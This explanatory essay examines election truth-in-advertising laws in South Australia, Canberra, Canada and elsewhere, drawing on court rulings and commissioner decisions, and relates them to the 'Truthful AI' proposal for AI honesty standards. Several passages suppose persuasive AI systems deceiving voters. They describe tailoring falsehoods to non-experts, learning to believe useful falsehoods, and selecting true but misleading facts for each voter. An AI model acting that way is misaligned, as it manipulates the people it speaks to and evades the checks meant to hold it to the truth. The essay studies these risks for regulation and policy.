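# Truth-in-advertising election laws and what they teach about honesty rules for persuasive AI

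## Election truth laws and the proposal to require honesty from AI

A truth-in-political-advertising law forbids false or misleading statements of fact in election advertising. South Australia has had one since 1985. The Australian Capital Territory, the self-governing territory around Canberra, adopted a close copy that took effect on 1 July 2021. Britain and Canada have narrower laws that cover false statements about candidates, and several American states had similar laws until courts struck them down. In 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at Oxford, proposed holding AI systems to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. The election laws are relevant to that proposal because they have already required officials and judges to decide whether persuasive claims were false, often in the last days of a campaign.

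### Goods and votes

Most democracies let parties lie about their rivals' plans, though they punish companies for lying about their products. In Britain, for example, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which advertisers largely fund, enforces a code against misleading ads, but the code exempts any ad whose principal function is to influence voters. Parties cannot buy time on British television or radio, so in practice the exemption applies to posters, newspaper ads and online ads.

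Until the late 1990s, the ASA partly regulated political advertising. The ASA's *Most political players shun ad standards that big companies sign up to* explains why it stopped. Campaigns are short, so an investigation would probably still be open after polling day. The Human Rights Act 1998 raised doubts about restraining political speech, and neither the Conservatives nor Labour would agree to put all of their advertising under the code. Lord Rodgers, then the ASA's chairman, also made the standard case for counterspeech, the practice of answering a false statement with more speech instead of a legal penalty. He thought the best antidote to a misleading political ad was argument in "the cut-and-thrust of open debate".

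The ASA (2024) held the same position about 25 years later, though it expressed sympathy for people who want political ads to meet the same standard as other ads. A regulator would have to rule quickly and still give the advertiser a fair chance to respond. It would also have to separate fact from opinion, which is hard, and the party that lost a ruling would turn against the regulator.

Some of these reasons apply more widely than others. Consent matters to the ASA because no statute backs it. A parliament can bind the parties by law without their formal agreement, although it needs their votes to pass that law. Acting quickly and separating fact from opinion are practical problems, and South Australia's record is relevant to both. The free-speech objection remains even if a law is administered well.

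Hill, Douglass and Baltutis (2022), in *How and Why to Regulate False Political Advertising in Australia*, concede that any limit on speech risks harming the freedom that democracy needs, but they still favor regulation. They argue that a voter who relies on faulty information has not made an authentic choice, and that losers are less willing to accept the result of an election decided that way. They cite the Australian Labor Party's 2016 "Mediscare" campaign, about the future of public health insurance, and the conservative Coalition's 2019 claim that Labor planned a death tax. A ban on false statements of fact might well not cover either example, because both concerned what a rival would do in office.

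### The kinds of law

Laws against election falsehoods differ mainly in which falsehoods they cover, and the Australian Capital Territory's Electoral Act (ACT Government, 2026) includes all the common types of law. Section 297 forbids material likely to mislead an elector about casting a vote. Section 300 forbids false and defamatory statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Section 297A, the newest, forbids misleading statements of fact in election advertisements generally.

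Bans on lies about how to vote are the narrowest election truth laws. They cover the mechanics of an election, such as how to mark a ballot, but not the arguments between parties. In 1981 the High Court of Australia read a ban on misleading people about "the casting of" their vote as covering only the act of voting, not the reasons for preferring one candidate to another. Farrell (2026), in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?*, gives an example from the 2022 federal election. Advance, a conservative campaign group, ran ads saying that the Chinese Communist Party wanted Australians to vote Labor. The Australian Electoral Commission objected only to a tick in the ballot square, which implied that a ticked ballot was valid. Advance had to replace the tick with a number, but the law gave the commission no grounds to object to the rest.

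Canada added another such rule with the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which received assent on 18 June. The Government of Canada said in March that the new offence covers false or misleading information about election activities or the voting process, and applies only to someone who knows the information is false and intends to disrupt the election or affect its result. It does not cover parody, satire or statements believed in good faith.

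Laws against false statements about candidates protect the candidate's reputation as well as the voter. In Britain, the *Representation of the People Act 1983* forbids anyone to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result, unless the publisher believed the statement on reasonable grounds. The Act covers a leaflet that falsely accuses a candidate of theft, but not one that misstates the candidate's tax policy.

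The *Canada Elections Act* (2000) instead lists the kinds of false statement it prohibits. During the election period, nobody may, with the intention of affecting the result, falsely state that a candidate, a party leader or a public figure associated with a party has committed an offence, has been charged with one or is under investigation. The same rule covers false statements about such a person's citizenship, place of birth, education, professional qualifications or membership of a group. A list like this spares the adjudicator some hard questions, because a university degree is easier to check than a person's "character".

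Ohio went much further. *Section 3517.21* of the Ohio Revised Code covers false statements on any subject about a candidate if they were designed to promote or defeat the candidate and the speaker knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Minnesota had a comparable law. Federal courts struck both down on free-speech grounds, although the Ohio Revised Code (2025) still includes the section.

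### Section 113

South Australia's law applies whatever the falsehood is about. Its drafters had a recent failure to learn from: the federal parliament had passed a ban on untrue election advertising in 1983 and repealed it in 1984, after a parliamentary committee criticised its breadth. Section 113 of the state's Electoral Act 1985 is tighter. It makes it an offence to publish an electoral advertisement containing "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact" if that statement is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The offence has these elements:

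1. Someone authorises, causes or permits the publication. The medium does not matter, so a social media post counts as much as a television spot.
2. The thing published is an electoral advertisement. The Electoral Commission of South Australia gives the statutory definition, an advertisement containing matter "calculated to affect the result of an election".
3. It contains a statement of fact, or something that presents itself as one: a claim that evidence can show to be true or false when it is made, unlike an opinion or a prediction.
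4. The statement is both inaccurate and misleading. On the wording, a slip that misleads nobody is no offence, and neither is an accurate statement that leaves a false impression.
5. It is so to a material extent, a threshold that excludes trivial inaccuracies.

The section applies only to advertisements, so it doesn't cover most political talk. Hill and colleagues take "advertisement" to mean a notice or public announcement, which excludes debates, interviews and stump speeches. A candidate can therefore say in a speech what they could not lawfully print on a poster. In *Cameron v Becker* (1995), Justice Lander of the state's Supreme Court described the section as aimed at a "very small class of persons in very narrow circumstances".

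A dispute from the 2022 state election shows how the elements fit together. Labor advertised that ambulance ramping, the queueing of ambulances outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever", and the Liberal Party objected. The claim could be checked against figures, even though it sounds like an opposition party's ordinary complaint. According to Farrell, ambulances spent 1,522 hours ramped in February 2022, down 47 percent from 2,868 hours in October 2021. The electoral commissioner had Labor withdraw the ad and publish a retraction in terms the commissioner requested.

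The maximum fine under the current law is $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a body corporate, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Electoral Advertising*. The section does not provide for a prison term. Advertisers have a defence if they took no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that the statement was inaccurate and misleading.

Most of the section's practical force comes from a power that parliament added in 1997. A commissioner who is satisfied that an ad breaks the rule may request that the advertiser withdraw it, publish a retraction in specified terms, or both. The Act uses the word "request", although the commission's guidance uses "require". The commissioner cannot compel these steps but can apply to the Supreme Court, which may order them if it is satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt that the ad breaks the rule. Ignoring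 a request can still lead to a larger fine, because a court that later convicts the advertiser will take its response into account when setting the fine.

Section 297A in Canberra repeats the core words almost exactly and gives the commissioner the same power to ask, but some details differ. The maximum fine is 50 penalty units, and the territory sets the value of a unit separately. The Supreme Court need only be "satisfied" before it orders a retraction; the section does not mention reasonable doubt. The territory's rules also cover a little more material. The ACT Electoral Commission defines electoral matter as matter "intended or likely to affect voting", and includes any comment on the performance of the government, the opposition or a candidate.

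Farrell notes that no other Australian jurisdiction has followed. Wales legislated on false election statements in 2026. The territory held its first election under section 297A only in late 2024, a date the Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024) had listed in advance, so most of the evidence on how such a broad law works comes from South Australia.

### Truthful AI and honest AI

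Section 113 applies to advertisements in any medium, so a party is in the same position whether a chatbot or an intern writes its false leaflet. South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* added separate rules on artificially generated advertisements and left section 113 unchanged. But persuasive AI content includes more than advertising. It covers any text, speech, images or conversation that an AI system produces to change what people believe or how they vote. A voter who spends twenty minutes asking a chatbot about immigration has probably not seen an "advertisement", because nobody authorised the particular sentences, and no rival party will read the transcript and complain.

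The proposal for a general truth standard for AI systems comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), written when AI-produced text was still fairly rare. A system built to sell something will choose the sentences most likely to lead to a sale, and if truth plays no part in the choice, some of those sentences will be false. One system could tell different falsehoods to millions of people. It could also mislead those who know least about a subject while giving accurate answers to experts, so that the people able to expose a falsehood never see it. A campaign can't do this with a billboard, because its opponents can read it too.

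Evans and colleagues separate two things that ordinary speech runs together. An AI system is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if its statements match what it believes. Their illustration is a system that reports on something in the sky. Suppose the object is a plane and the system takes it for a bird. If it says "It's a bird", it is honest but has said something false. If it says "It's a plane", it has told the truth dishonestly. For every statement S:

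- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that states only what it believes, and believes only what is true, is truthful. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee this, because an honest system can have false beliefs.

The proposal would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, which depends on whether a system believes what it says. A judge can compare a statement with the facts, but it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, let alone how an outsider would check. An honesty standard would also leave a loophole. If training rewards a system both for a useful falsehood and for passing an honesty test, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. The minimum standard would prohibit only negligent falsehoods,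 which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

They also think the standard for AI can be stricter than the one for people, partly because fewer people will defend a machine's right to lie. That conclusion may be hasty, because a company that deploys the machine can reply that the speech is its own.

Election laws already differ in a similar way. Section 113 depends on whether an ad matches the facts, so it is close to a truthfulness rule. Canada's new offence also depends on what the speaker knew, so it is closer to an honesty rule. None of these laws is a full honesty rule, because none punishes a true statement by someone who thought it was false.

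Anyone who wants to impose an honesty rule on persuasive AI must decide which statements it covers, how wrong a statement must be to break it, and what the developer must have known or been able to find out. They must also decide who judges. In South Australia, an electoral commissioner does this, with a court as a backup. Evans and colleagues suggest adjudication bodies to rule on individual statements when somebody challenges them, and certification bodies to assess whole systems. They leave open whether governments or the industry should set these up, but they clearly warn that a political faction could capture whatever body rules on truth and use it for censorship or propaganda.

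## Telling a statement of fact from an opinion or a prediction

Anyone judging a persuasive claim must first decide whether it is the kind that can be false. Section 113 covers only statements of fact, partly because an adjudicator who wants to correct an ad has to rule before polling day. A commissioner could check Labor's 2022 claim about ambulance ramping against the recorded hours, but could not check a prediction such as "the other side will wreck the hospitals" that way, because the events have not happened yet. Evidence may change somebody's opinion about whether a premier has been a disappointment, but it cannot settle the question.

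The federal ban that parliament repealed in 1984 covered any statement in an election ad that was untrue or likely to mislead, not only statements of fact. Yee-Fui Ng (2025), a law academic at Monash University who interviewed politicians and party officials about the Australian laws, notes that the difficulty of distinguishing facts from predictions and opinions was one of the concerns behind the repeal. She recommends that these laws cover only statements of fact, which she concedes makes them less effective but thinks keeps them enforceable and constitutional. The Electoral Commission of South Australia also reads section 113 narrowly, excluding statements of intention and broad claims about past success or failure.

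### The test from defamation law

Campaigners usually mix fact and opinion, so adjudicators need a way to tell them apart. South Australia took its method from defamation law, where a publisher can defend a damaging statement as "fair comment" only if it was comment rather than a statement of fact. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Channel Seven Adelaide Pty Ltd v Manock* (2007). In March 2004 Channel Seven promoted an upcoming television item about the murder trials of Henry Keogh. The presenter announced "the new Keogh facts" and "the evidence they kept to themselves" while the screen showed Colin Manock, a forensic pathologist who had testified for the prosecution. Manock sued, and the channel argued that its statements were only comment.

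The court held that these were statements of fact. It asked how an ordinary, reasonable viewer would understand the words. Such a viewer is more likely to recognise an opinion when the facts behind it are apparent. Those facts may appear in the publication, be clearly referred to there, or be so well known that they need no mention. A viewer will take an assertion with no visible basis as fact. Channel Seven's promotion gave viewers no supporting facts and only promised them for later.

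Whether a statement counts as fact or comment depends on how readers would understand it, not just on its wording. Even a flat allegation can be comment if readers would take it as an inference from other facts in front of them, while calling someone "untrustworthy" or "cruel" sounds like opinion but can imply that the person did something in particular. The defence of comment requires the underlying facts to be true, but it protects foolish and obstinate opinions as well as wise ones. Chief Justice Gleeson added that brief advertisements are sometimes poorly suited to this defence, because it is hard to achieve the impact they aim for while making an allegation recognisable as comment. Most election advertising faces this difficulty.

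### "Soft on crime"

Justice Vanstone applied the *Manock* test to section 113 in *Hanna v Sibbons* (2010). Kris Hanna had held the state seat of Mitchell since 1997, at first for Labor, and lost it to a Labor candidate in 2010. During the campaign, Labor distributed four sets of leaflets that called him soft on crime, drugs and "hoons" (reckless drivers). The leaflets printed extracts from his speeches beside these labels, quoting from Hansard, the official record of parliament. Hanna asked the Court of Disputed Returns to overturn the result.

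One leaflet quoted part of a speech to show that Hanna opposed longer prison terms for violent offenders. Hanna replied that the extract misrepresented him. In the full speech, the objection to longer terms was that they would do little to reduce crime.

The judge first noted that Hanna admitted saying the words and objected only to the conclusion Labor drew from them. The leaflet printed that conclusion next to the quotation, so readers could decide whether the quotation justified it. Anyone could look up the missing context in Hansard. "Soft on crime" was therefore an opinion based on facts that the leaflet disclosed, and the petition failed. Hanna was later accused under a similar rule. InDaily's *Mayor to plead guilty to election breach* (2020) reported that he would admit publishing an inaccurate statement in his 2018 campaign for mayor.

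The reasoning is weakest where it relies on Hansard, because few people who find a leaflet in the letterbox will go and read the speech. But a stricter judge would have had to decide how much of a speech a leaflet must quote, and whether opposing longer prison sentences for a good reason still counts as being soft on crime. Voters in Mitchell were entitled to answer the second question for themselves.

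The case would have been harder without the quotations. Under the *Manock* test, the phrase "soft on crime" alone might count as a statement of fact, because it suggests that Hanna had done something specific, such as voting for lighter sentences. But it is hard to say what evidence would prove or disprove that Hanna was "soft". Whether readers can see the basis of a claim is therefore a separate question from whether evidence can settle it, even if the two usually have the same answer.

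Whether someone expressed an opinion is a matter of fact, so quoting an opinion protects an advertiser only if the quotation is accurate. In 2024 Labor in Canberra ran an ad that quoted Leanne Castley, the Liberal deputy leader, as saying that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". According to Ng, Castley's position was that women should not readily be able to get an abortion on request. The territory's commissioner upheld a complaint about the ad.

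### The $302 forecast

The hardest South Australian example looks like a pure prediction. In October 2017 Steven Marshall, who led the state's Liberal opposition, announced an energy policy that included a new power link to New South Wales and subsidies for household batteries. He said the policy would cut power bills by an average of $302 a year by 2021–22. Three days before the March 2018 election the electoral commissioner, Mick Sherry, ruled the claim inaccurate and misleading and told the party to retract it.

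InDaily's *Marshall doubles down on energy claims as Electoral Commissioner flexes muscles* reports that the Liberals had relied on modelling by the consultancy ACIL Allen, which credited their policy with only $60 to $70 of the annual saving. The other $230 or so would arrive whether or not the plan went ahead. Marshall conceded this within days of the announcement, but his party kept using the figure, including in automated phone calls.

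The claim therefore combined a forecast that bills would fall by $302 with a claim that the Liberal policy would produce the whole saving. The commissioner did not rule on whether the forecast would come true. The second part was a claim about cause that anyone could check in 2018, and it contradicted the modelling that the party itself cited. Marshall protested that the commissioner was "not disputing the $302 figure", which was correct but did not answer the finding.

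Marshall's better argument was that his party had published the modelling in full, as SBS reported in *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*. If Hansard could supply the context missing from Labor's leaflets, the consultants' report could arguably do the same for the Liberals. The cases probably differ because Labor quoted Hanna's words and then judged them, whereas the Liberals misdescribed their own source. Also, someone who answers an automated call doesn't have the modelling in front of them. Sherry's ruling has less authority than a court's, and Marshall refused to retract, but the ruling is consistent with the *Manock* requirement that comment rest on true facts.

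Claims about a rival's plans work in much the same way. In the same week, Sherry ruled against a flyer from Labor senator Alex Gallacher that said "the Libs" had a secret plan to cut $557 million from the state's share of national sales tax. The flyer implied that Marshall and the state Liberals were involved, and Gallacher retracted it. In 2021 the commissioner asked the Liberals to correct a flyer warning that dozens of properties would have to go "under Labor's plan" to extend the O-Bahn, Adelaide's guided busway, because there was no evidence that Labor had such a plan. Both flyers warned about the future, but they also claimed that a plan already existed, which is a statement of fact. The 2019 federal claim that Labor planned a death tax is therefore closer to a statement of fact than a bare warning about taxes would be.

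### The retreat to scare predictions

A campaigner can respond by dropping the plan and keeping the warning. Mark Fletcher (2025), who researches the public understanding of law at the Australian National University, made this argument to a parliamentary inquiry in Canberra when he called for the repeal of section 297A. He thinks the section encourages "more sophisticated liars" rather than truthful candidates. In his reading of *Hanna v Sibbons*, Labor escaped even though the facts supporting its opinion were "flimsy", and professional campaigners have learned to prefer opinions and predictions. He also argues that the Canberra abortion ad would have been lawful if Labor had merely asked whether voters could trust the rival leader with their right to an abortion.

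The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Proof Transcript of Evidence* (2025) records Fletcher's own example, in which an opponent says that Fletcher will convert Canberra's trams to diesel. Fletcher has no good remedy, because he cannot prove what he will or won't do in office. When a committee member asked for evidence that the law has this effect, Fletcher pointed to the South Australian case law. Those cases show that the escape route exists, but not how many campaigners use it.

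Jay Weatherill, South Australia's Premier until 2018, told the same hearing that the law has a large effect even though it doesn't cover opinions. His party's secretary insisted on a dossier of evidence with each piece of campaign material, and a ruling against the party could ruin a day of campaigning. Ng heard from other South Australians that party officials and lawyers examine the wording of every ad. These checks could make ads more accurate or just help parties avoid breaking the law, since a lawyer who spots a false claim can correct it or turn it into a question.

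A more direct reply is that most scare predictions need facts to be convincing. A warning that a rival will close the local hospital is stronger if the rival has closed others or plans to close this one, and the law covers claims about either. A campaigner who can only say that the other side will do something awful loses the details that make the warning convincing. This seems plausible, though voters who already distrust a party may not need details.

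Fletcher would replace section 297A with a code of conduct against deceptive behaviour. After the election, an integrity commissioner would report on breaches and the Assembly would deal with them. The code could cover the loaded questions that section 297A misses. But the Assembly would act only after people had voted, and politicians would be judging one another. The committee recorded his objection in the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* (2026) but did not recommend repeal. It asked the government to consider banning the use of candidates' names and likenesses without their consent, which would not stop a scare prediction about a party.

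### One AI-written claim in several versions

An invented example shows how the distinction between fact and opinion or prediction would apply to AI output. A party asks a language model for an ad against the state government. Spending on agency nurses in country hospitals fell by 12 percent last year, but spending on permanent nurses rose by more, and the total number of nurses grew. The government has no plan to cut nursing.

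| Version | Text | Would a section 113 rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bald fact | "The government got rid of one in eight country nurses last year." | Yes. Staffing figures show that it is false. |
| Sourced inference | "Budget papers show a 12 percent cut in spending on agency nurses in country hospitals. This government has given up on the country." | Probably not. The figure is accurate, and readers can see what the conclusion rests on. |
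| Forecast | "Re-elect this government and your hospital will run out of nurses." | No. Nobody can test it before the vote. |
| Forecast with a false premise | "Under the government's plan to cut country nurses, your hospital will close." | Yes. The plan does not exist. |

All four versions leave a reader worried about a nursing cut that did not happen, yet the rule would cover only two of them. A system trained to persuade while avoiding penalties would probably come to rely on the sourced inference and the plain forecast. The sourced inference is the bigger worry with AI. Somebody at Labor had to search Hanna's speeches for usable lines, but a language model can search the whole public record in minutes and choose, for each reader, the true but flimsy fact most likely to persuade them.

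AI systems could be rewarded for showing their sources, but Canberra is weak evidence that a legal rule produces better sourcing. Parties there already cite sources in their ads, and Labor's state secretary told Ng that almost all of his party's ads carried quotes and sources. The party officials she interviewed said the law had not changed how they checked their ads, though, and the secretary credited the sourcing to a well-informed electorate.

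Sources make errors easier to find. The Liberals' own published modelling showed that the $302 claim was wrong. But the case also shows a bad incentive, because a party that published no modelling and simply promised cheaper power would have been much safer from a ruling. A rule for AI would have to do more than reward citations. Someone would need to check that the source supports the claim and, if the developer keeps records of what the system retrieved, whether the system left out contrary evidence. In the nursing example, the figures for permanent staff might well have been in the same budget papers. A judge could not have reconstructed what Labor's researchers read in Hansard and left out.

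Such a rule need not reward empty hedging. Under the *Manock* test, putting "in my view" before a bare allegation does not by itself turn it into comment, because an ordinary reader still cannot see what it is based on. But words that signal opinion do help readers recognise one, so systems would still gain something by adding them. The rule would not cover plain forecasts. An honesty rule might cover some of them, since an examiner could ask the same system, in a neutral setting, how likely the hospital is to run out of nurses. If it usually answers "very unlikely" but tells voters that the hospital will run out, there is reason to think the forecast is dishonest, even though nobody can yet show that it is false.

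## When a statement is inaccurate, misleading and serious enough

A statement of fact in an ad breaks section 113 only if it is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". A statement is inaccurate if it is demonstrably incorrect. It is misleading if it is likely to lead someone into an error of conduct, thought or judgement. Judges have described the threshold for "a material extent" in different ways.

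### The "preferences" advertisement

The clearest ruling on the first two parts came from the 1997 state election. The Liberals advertised in *The Advertiser*, an Adelaide newspaper, that a vote for Labor would make its leader, Mike Rann, premier. They said that, "thanks to preferences", a vote for an independent or for the Democrats, a minor party, would do the same. South Australians rank the candidates on their ballot papers. When a candidate is eliminated from the count, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the voter's next choice.

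In *King v Electoral Commission* (1998), Justice Prior of the Court of Disputed Returns found that the ad breached section 113. It was inaccurate because a vote for an independent or a Democrat does not, through preferences, "give you" a Labor premier. It was misleading because it suggested that preferences flow to Labor automatically, when the voter decides where they go. In an interview for *Truth in Political Advertising Laws* (Ng 2024), Rann recalled that the electoral commissioner had decided against the Liberals before the case reached court.

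The ad failed both tests for almost the same reason. This overlap is probably common, since a party has little reason to pay for a falsehood that would mislead nobody. The error was about how ballots work, which anyone could look up in 1997, even though the claim sounded like a prediction about who would be premier.

Inaccuracy is harder to establish when the claim is about a secret. In May 2021 Peter Malinauskas, then the state's Labor opposition leader, posted on Facebook that the Liberal government was secretly planning to cut more doctors and nurses. The commissioner asked for a retraction, and Malinauskas posted one saying that the statement was incorrect and that his office lacked the evidence to support it. But a claim can lack evidence and still be true. The commission says the complainant must show that a statement is inaccurate, yet a government accused of a secret plan can do little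 more than deny having one. In practice, the commissioner seems to treat a factual accusation made without evidence as inaccurate.

### How much error is material

Material extent is a question of degree. Ng's interim report for the Susan McKinnon Foundation, which commissioned her interviews, gives an example of an error that fell below the threshold. Somebody had claimed an overspend of $5 million when the true figure was $3.8 million. The claim exaggerated the overspend by almost a third, but the overspend was real and ran to millions of dollars.

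Australia's Federal Court had already interpreted "material" in an immigration case, *Dela Cruz* (1992), where it said that a material falsehood must be "of moment or of significance" and more than trivial. In *Featherston v Tully (No 2)* (2002), Justice Bleby seemed to set a much higher bar for section 113. He took its materiality requirement to mean that, given the statements, electors "did not in fact have a fair and free opportunity" to choose the candidate whom the majority might prefer.

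That sounds like a test of whether the ad changed the result, which is hard to reconcile with *King*. Justice Prior found a breach there even though he also found that the ads had not affected the result and were unlikely to. The Supreme Court had found a breach in *Cameron v Becker* without considering the result.

Ravi Baltutis, who has written on the South Australian law, offers a way to reconcile the cases. On his reading of *Featherston*, which the Susan McKinnon Foundation report adopts, the court asks whether the ad probably misled a substantial number of electors, not who would otherwise have won. An ad that deceives thousands of people in a safe seat would be material even if the same candidate wins easily. This reading fits *King*, but it is still stricter than the test in *Dela Cruz*, because a significant error might reach only a few voters.

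Part of the confusion probably arises because losing candidates have combined section 113 claims with petitions to void the election. A petition depends on whether the lie affected the result, but a breach of section 113 does not. Jay Weatherill, the former premier, gave Ng an example of how hard that effect is to prove. If the winning margin is 150 votes, the petitioner has to find 76 people, among some 20,000 voters, who changed their vote because of the lie. He suggested making the person who lied prove that the lie had not affected the result.

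The electoral commissioner nevertheless found the threshold a burden. After the 2009 Frome by-election, she recommended removing the words "misleading to a material extent". She objected to having to prove that an ad would affect the outcome, although Justice Prior had required no such proof eleven years earlier. The Crown Solicitor's Office, which advises the commission, had concluded in most cases that nobody could prove the statements in a complaint were misleading to that extent.

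The commissioner's proposal would have let the commission judge ads "based on accuracy alone". That would be simpler, but it would make a leaflet with the wrong opening date for a clinic unlawful even if no voter cared about the date. There is also a constitutional reason to keep the threshold. The High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the Australian Constitution, and its proportionality test requires a law's benefits to justify the burden on that freedom. Punishing minor errors would add to the burden and do very little for voters. This argument is stronger against the commissioner's proposal than against one that kept the word "misleading", which already excludes many harmless errors.

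The threshold does not grade the breaches that pass it. In 2014 Weatherill, then premier, posted on Facebook that a new code of conduct meant shoppers could "rest assured" that eggs accredited as free-range really were. The code was not yet in force, and the commission required Labor to correct the post and publish a retraction. Weatherill later complained to Ng that a minor technical breach gets the same finding, and the same publicity, as a big lie about a central issue. So a party caught in a big lie can look for a trivial breach by its opponent and say that both sides are as bad as each other. He recommended a materiality threshold, but section 113 already has one. Solving the problem he describes would need something else, such as a published statement of how serious each breach was.

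### "Worse than ever"

The 2022 dispute over ambulance ramping concerned a Labor ad, first aired on 28 February, in which an ambulance officer, Ashleigh Frier, said that "ramping is worse than ever". Taken literally, that is true only if no earlier month was worse. According to the figures from Farrell, ramping totalled 2,868 hours in October 2021 and 1,522 in February, so the claim was inaccurate. It was also misleading because viewers would think the problem was at its peak when it had almost halved.

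The error was also clearly material. The ad was the centrepiece of a campaign about health, and it got the direction of change wrong, whereas the $5 million claim had exaggerated something true.

According to InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022), Reggie Martin, Labor's secretary at the time, defended the ad by saying that no ramping figures for 2022 were available when it went to air. This bears on whether Labor was at fault, but it doesn't make the statement accurate, and it would not excuse running the ad again once the figures were out. Labor might have done better to dispute the measure, since "worse" could refer to total hours of ramping or to the longest individual wait.

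The same sentence would have been accurate 20 months later. InDaily's *Ambulance response times better but an ‘awful lot of work’ still needed* (2024) reported that ramping reached a record 4,285 hours in November 2023, when Malinauskas was premier.

It is less clear whether Labor obeyed the ruling. The commissioner ordered the party to withdraw the ad on the night of Thursday 17 March, two days before the election, and the next day InDaily's *Barbs fly as leaders make their final poll pitch* (2022) described the ad as "pulled". But a blackout on election advertising on radio and television had begun at the end of Wednesday, so by the time of the order Labor could not lawfully have broadcast either the ad or a correction.

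That left corrections in print and online. In June a Liberal MP, Vincent Tarzia, asked whether Labor had followed the commissioner's directions. The Parliament of South Australia's *Estimates Committee A* (2022) records that the Attorney-General, Kyam Maher, declined to answer and gave him the address of Labor's head office. The commissioner was still considering further action in August, but he referred no one for prosecution over the 2022 election.

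According to the Susan McKinnon Foundation report, one party refused to retract an ad in 2022, on detailed advice from a senior barrister. The report names neither the party nor the ad. It could have been Labor and the ramping ad, but the news coverage does not establish that. The report says people regarded the refusal as unprecedented, which is odd because Steven Marshall had refused to retract his $302 claim four years earlier.

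### "And" or "or"

South Australia's commissioner cannot act against a true statement, however misleading it is. The need to show both faults is the most significant element of the offence, according to ECSA's *After the election*, part of the review of the 2022 poll by the Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA). Replacing "and" with "or" would remove it. Suppose Labor had used the ramping figures in other ways in March 2022:

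| Claim | Inaccurate? | Misleading? | Under "and" | Under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ramping is worse than ever." | Yes | Yes | Breach | Breach |
| "Ambulances spent 2,886 hours ramped in October." | Yes, two digits are swapped | No | No breach | Breach, unless the error must be material |
| "Ambulances spent 2,868 hours ramped in October." | No | Yes, if viewers take it as the current position | No breach | Breach |
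| "Ramping fell to 1,522 hours in February, and that is still too many." | No | No | No breach | No breach |

The third claim would have helped Labor nearly as much as the one it ran. In 2021 Zali Steggall, an independent member of the federal parliament, proposed a bill that might have covered it, but the bill did not pass. It was modelled on section 113 but applied to statements of fact that were misleading or deceptive, or likely to be, so accuracy would not have been a complete defence.

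Supporters of such wording can point to consumer law, which bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade. Luke Beck, a law professor cited in the Susan McKinnon Foundation report, says such standards have applied to commercial advertising for decades and people understand them well. But what the buyer of a phone plan needs to know is usually fairly clear, whereas parties in an election disagree about which facts matter. Almost any true claim leaves out something the other side thinks essential. A commissioner ruling on the October figure would have to decide which months voters ought to compare.

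A court might also apply the wider wording so leniently that it changed little. The challenge to Labor's selective quotation in *Hanna v Sibbons* failed partly because the full speeches were in Hansard. If context that anyone can look up stops a statement from misleading, the October ad would not count as misleading once the February figure was public.

### An AI that states only true facts

In March 2024, a chatbot instructed to persuade voters without saying anything false could have used true figures on ramping to make the Labor government look good or bad. It could have told one voter that ramping had fallen by 528 hours since November, and another that February's total was more than 2,200 hours higher than in February 2022. Or it could have avoided ramping and repeated the government's figure that ambulances were reaching an extra 1,190 people on time in life-threatening emergencies.

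None of this would breach a rule against inaccurate and misleading statements. The chatbot would also count as truthful and, presumably, honest under the definitions in *Truthful AI*.

The "or" wording could cover it, but only if an adjudicator can identify the false belief the chatbot encouraged. This is easier with a conversation than with a leaflet, because the voter's question can set the comparison. If a voter asks whether ramping has improved since the 2022 election, the relevant figures are 1,522 hours in February 2022 and 3,757 in February 2024. The answer "It has fallen by 528 hours since November" is accurate but misleading, and an adjudicator can see this without having a view on health policy. Whether the answer misled would be far more debatable if the voter had only asked what the government was doing about ambulances. Someone who asks for the best case for Labor expects a one-sided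 answer, so choosing favourable facts does not by itself mislead them.

A rule about individual statements would still miss a lot. A chatbot might give a voter thirty true facts in twenty minutes, none of them misleading on its own, and leave out the one that would have changed the voter's mind. To catch that omission, an adjudicator would have to look at the whole conversation.

The threshold of material extent would also need attention. If *Featherston* requires an ad to have misled a substantial number of voters, that test works for a newspaper ad, which makes the same claim to every reader. But a chatbot could mislead each of the 76 voters in Weatherill's example with a different selection of facts. No single selection would reach a substantial number of voters, but together they could decide the seat. The *Dela Cruz* meaning suits AI better, because an adjudicator can ask whether an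 error was significant in a single conversation. To apply the *Featherston* test, an adjudicator would have to add up the effects of many conversations, which an outsider could not do without the operator's logs.

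## Whether the speaker must know the statement is false

Reggie Martin defended Labor's ramping ad by saying that no figures for 2022 were available. This was an argument about fault, the state of mind or lack of care that a law requires in addition to falsehood. An ad can be false even though nobody who worked on it had reason to doubt it, and election truth laws differ on whether that is an offence.

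South Australia imposes strict liability, so the prosecution need not prove that the advertiser knew, or should have known, that the statement was false. Canada's offence requires knowledge. Ohio's statute requires either knowledge or recklessness, which means publishing a statement despite being aware that it may well be false.

| Law | What the accuser must prove about the statement | What the accuser must prove about the speaker | Is a sincere but careless mistake an offence? |
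|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, section 113 | It is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent | Nothing about knowledge, though the advertiser can raise a defence | Yes |
| Ohio, section 3517.21 | It is a false statement about a candidate | The speaker meant to promote or defeat the candidate, and knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was | No, unless the speaker was aware of the risk |
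| Canada, section 91 | It is false and of a kind on the statutory list | The speaker meant to affect the result and knew the statement was false | No |

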